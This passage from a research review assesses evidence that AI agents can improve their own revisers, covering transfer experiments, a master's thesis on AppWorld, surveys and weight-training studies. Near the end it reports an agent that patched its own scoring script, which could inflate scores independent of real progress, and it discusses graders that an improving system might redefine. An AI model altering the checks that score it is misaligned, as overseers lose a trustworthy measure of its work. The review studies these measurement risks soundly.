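The editable reviser did significantly better than the fixed one on both tasks. But the initial agent scored zero on paper decisions because it gave answers in the wrong format, so much of the difference may reflect the fixed reviser's failure to correct the format. That failure could also have held back progress on the robot task, because an agent that failed a short first test on either task got no full evaluation on the other. The editable reviser's lead over the version that people had adapted by hand was not statistically significant. Starting with a weak reviser can exaggerate the benefit of updating it, and the same is true of revising weak initial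 rules.

A second experiment is close to steps 4 and 5 above. Zhang and colleagues gave agents from the first experiment a new task, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. They froze the revisers and measured how much the score rose within 50 iterations. They also transferred each of the program's two parts separately.

| Part that does the task | Original reviser | Updated reviser |
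|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 0.000 | 0.620 |
| Transferred from the earlier tasks | 0.100 | 0.630 |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the updated reviser. In earlier runs, the revisers had added code for tracking scores and a memory of past attempts. According to one note, a change had made the agent accept 94% of papers, and the next note was a proposal for stricter rejection criteria. Keeping such records and acting on them could help with almost any task, so this result is the clearest evidence so far for the fourth claim.

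But here too, the agents scored zero at the start because of their answer format, so the experiment mostly shows which reviser can get a broken agent working. In a longer test of 200 iterations, every reviser could keep changing. Agents that started with the transferred program reached 0.640 and agents that started from scratch reached 0.610, but the difference was not significant. The transferred program may therefore have saved time without leading to a better result.

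Starting from a working agent would be a harder test. In one run, an updated reviser raised the score of an existing grading program from 0.670 to 0.700. Experimenters would also need to give the original reviser the same program to know whether the update mattered. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

### Two tests from a common starting point

Srikanth and colleagues tested their research agent as a reviser. Throughout the eight-day run, a commercial agent that people had developed over two years proposed the rewrites. In the new test, the research agent's step-47 version proposed them in one arm, and the commercial agent did so in the other. Both arms started by rewriting the step-47 version, and each had three runs of 50 steps.

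The average final score was 0.780 with the step-47 version as reviser and 0.782 with the product. The step-47 version got close to its final score after about 20 steps and the product after about 40. Srikanth and colleagues call the comparison inconclusive because there were so few runs, and more would have been very expensive.

The tie with the product shows only that the step-47 agent was about as good a reviser as a strong human design. The agent may still have become a better reviser than it was at the start. It descends from a much simpler agent that scored 0.703, well below the product's 0.749. A third arm using that initial agent as the reviser would show whether 47 steps of rewriting had improved the agent's ability to revise.

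Tan and colleagues found that an updated reviser produced larger gains than the original. Their system improves a model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, by changing its training data, instructions and tools, and weights. After one round, they made two copies of the improved system. The original reviser worked on one copy and the updated reviser on the other, with the same budget for the round. Over five runs, the original raised the average score on four benchmarks by a mean of 4.9 points and the updated one by 7.2.

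Over five rounds, the total gain was 20.7 points with the original reviser and 26.2 with the updated one. The gain per round fell in both arms, from 4.9 to 0.7 points with the original reviser and from 7.2 to 1.4 with the updated one. If the updated reviser's advantage is real, the reviser improved even though the score curve flattened. A slowing curve therefore doesn't rule out the fourth claim, just as an accelerating one doesn't prove it.

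The second round gives the cleanest comparison because in every later round the two arms start from different systems. Even in the second round, Tan and colleagues count the resources used to update the reviser under a separate budget. Giving the original reviser that extra budget would show whether the update was a better use of it.

### A prompt optimiser with a memory

*The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents*, a master's thesis by Yusen Hu (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University, tested the fourth claim on agents that learn through text alone. Hu started from Agentic Context Engineering, a design by Zhang and colleagues that stores rules as numbered items. The agent accumulates experience, but its reviser approaches each new task in the same way. Hu built two versions in which the reviser also keeps a memory from one task to the next. One version first built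 up this memory by retrying practice tasks.

The agents worked through AppWorld, a benchmark of phone and office apps, and saw each task only once. Neither version with a reviser memory reliably beat the matching design without one. With a smaller base model, the reviser with a memory wrote a much longer list of rules, and the agent did worse, possibly because nothing removed the less useful rules.

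AppWorld should favour learning from experience, since its tasks are related and the same apps recur. But this overlap may help the agent more than the reviser. Once the rules describe how the apps work, the reviser may have little left to learn about writing rules. The result therefore shows only that these two forms of memory brought no reliable benefit on AppWorld, and leaves open whether a reviser can learn across tasks.

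Hu also found that the original design did not consistently beat a static agent on Toolathlon, a harder and more varied set of tool-use tasks. An audit of 74 tasks that agents often failed found benchmark problems in all of them and well-supported agent errors in only 35. A reviser that treats every failure as the agent's mistake would learn the wrong lesson from many of these tasks, and a reviser that studies its own record of success would inherit the same errors. Because the audit covered only frequently failed tasks, it doesn't show how common such problems are in the whole benchmark.

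Editable revisers clearly beat fixed ones that were very poor. In *Hyperagents*, Srikanth and colleagues' test and the thesis, they showed no reliable advantage over revisers that people had designed carefully. The main exception is the 2.3-point advantage that Tan and colleagues reported.

### What the surveys count as evidence

Three surveys from 2026 agree that repeated gains don't prove recursive self-improvement, but they don't all define it in the same way.

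Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, set nearly the same standard as the fixed-reviser test, requiring the original and revised revisers to start from the same system with matched budgets. They add that an agent's current score can be a poor guide to how well its descendants will do, so a better agent is not necessarily a better reviser. They also note that revisers can use very different amounts of resources to produce the same number of candidates, which is a weakness of the measure in *Hyperagents*. They accept Tan and colleagues' result as evidence for the particular setting tested.

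*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines separately whether systems get better at tasks, keep their earlier abilities and improve how they produce updates. It concludes that some systems have improved how they produce updates in limited settings, but none has shown reliably accelerating improvement.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a review of 1,250 papers, draws a different distinction. It describes a system that improves against a fixed outside grader as doing bounded self-refinement. In open-ended recursive self-improvement, the system also changes the criteria or mechanism of improvement, and there is no fixed standard outside it. An agent that edits its reviser but is still scored on a fixed benchmark meets only part of this definition.

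The fixed-reviser test needs a grader that neither arm can change, because if one arm could redefine success, a higher score might only mean an easier test. The test therefore can't directly evaluate a system that sets its own standards. Experimenters could still let an agent revise its working criteria if they kept a separate grader for the final comparison. This would show whether the new criteria led to better results by the old standard, but not whether the new standard was better.

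### From rules to code and weights

The same basic design works for agents that change their code or weights, with the same starting system, equal budgets, held-out tasks and several complete runs. But separating the reviser from the agent is harder. With written rules, experimenters can copy the reviser's instructions and leave the agent's rules unchanged. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the same code performed tasks and made revisions, so an edit that improved one ability could change the other. *Hyperagents* divided the program into an agent and a reviser, which could then be transferred separately.

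Code can also change how much an agent gets from its budget. On two benchmarks, the final agent in Srikanth and colleagues' run used prompts typically about 50 times shorter than the initial agent's, so the same money could buy more steps. A comparison at equal numbers of steps would not show this gain in efficiency.

Another change shows why the grader needs protection. One of the scoring scripts failed every test case if one crashed, and the agent patched it to prevent this. The patch fixed a real fault, but it could also raise the score on that task even if the agent's research was no better. Experimenters could check for this by rescoring all the versions with the corrected script.

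When one model both does the task and revises itself, training its weights changes both abilities at once, much as rules and weights changed together in JERP. Experimenters can separate the two changes by saving the old and new weights and using each version in each role, as in the crossed design for writers and followers. Each additional run requires more training, which takes far more computation than editing text.

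*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of this problem by training a model to improve other models. The trained model proposes changes to how a small language model is built or trained, and the researchers test the proposals by running the training. On held-out tasks with the standard kind of language model, 70.4% of proposals made results worse before the proposing model was trained, compared with 39.2% afterwards. The average effect of a proposal changed from harmful to helpful.

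This is good evidence that training can make a model better at proposing improvements. But the proposing model did not improve itself, because people designed its training procedure, which stayed the same. Most of the feedback came from another model's predictions of how well each proposal would work. When the researchers did not keep adding results from real training runs, those predictions eventually ranked proposals worse than chance.
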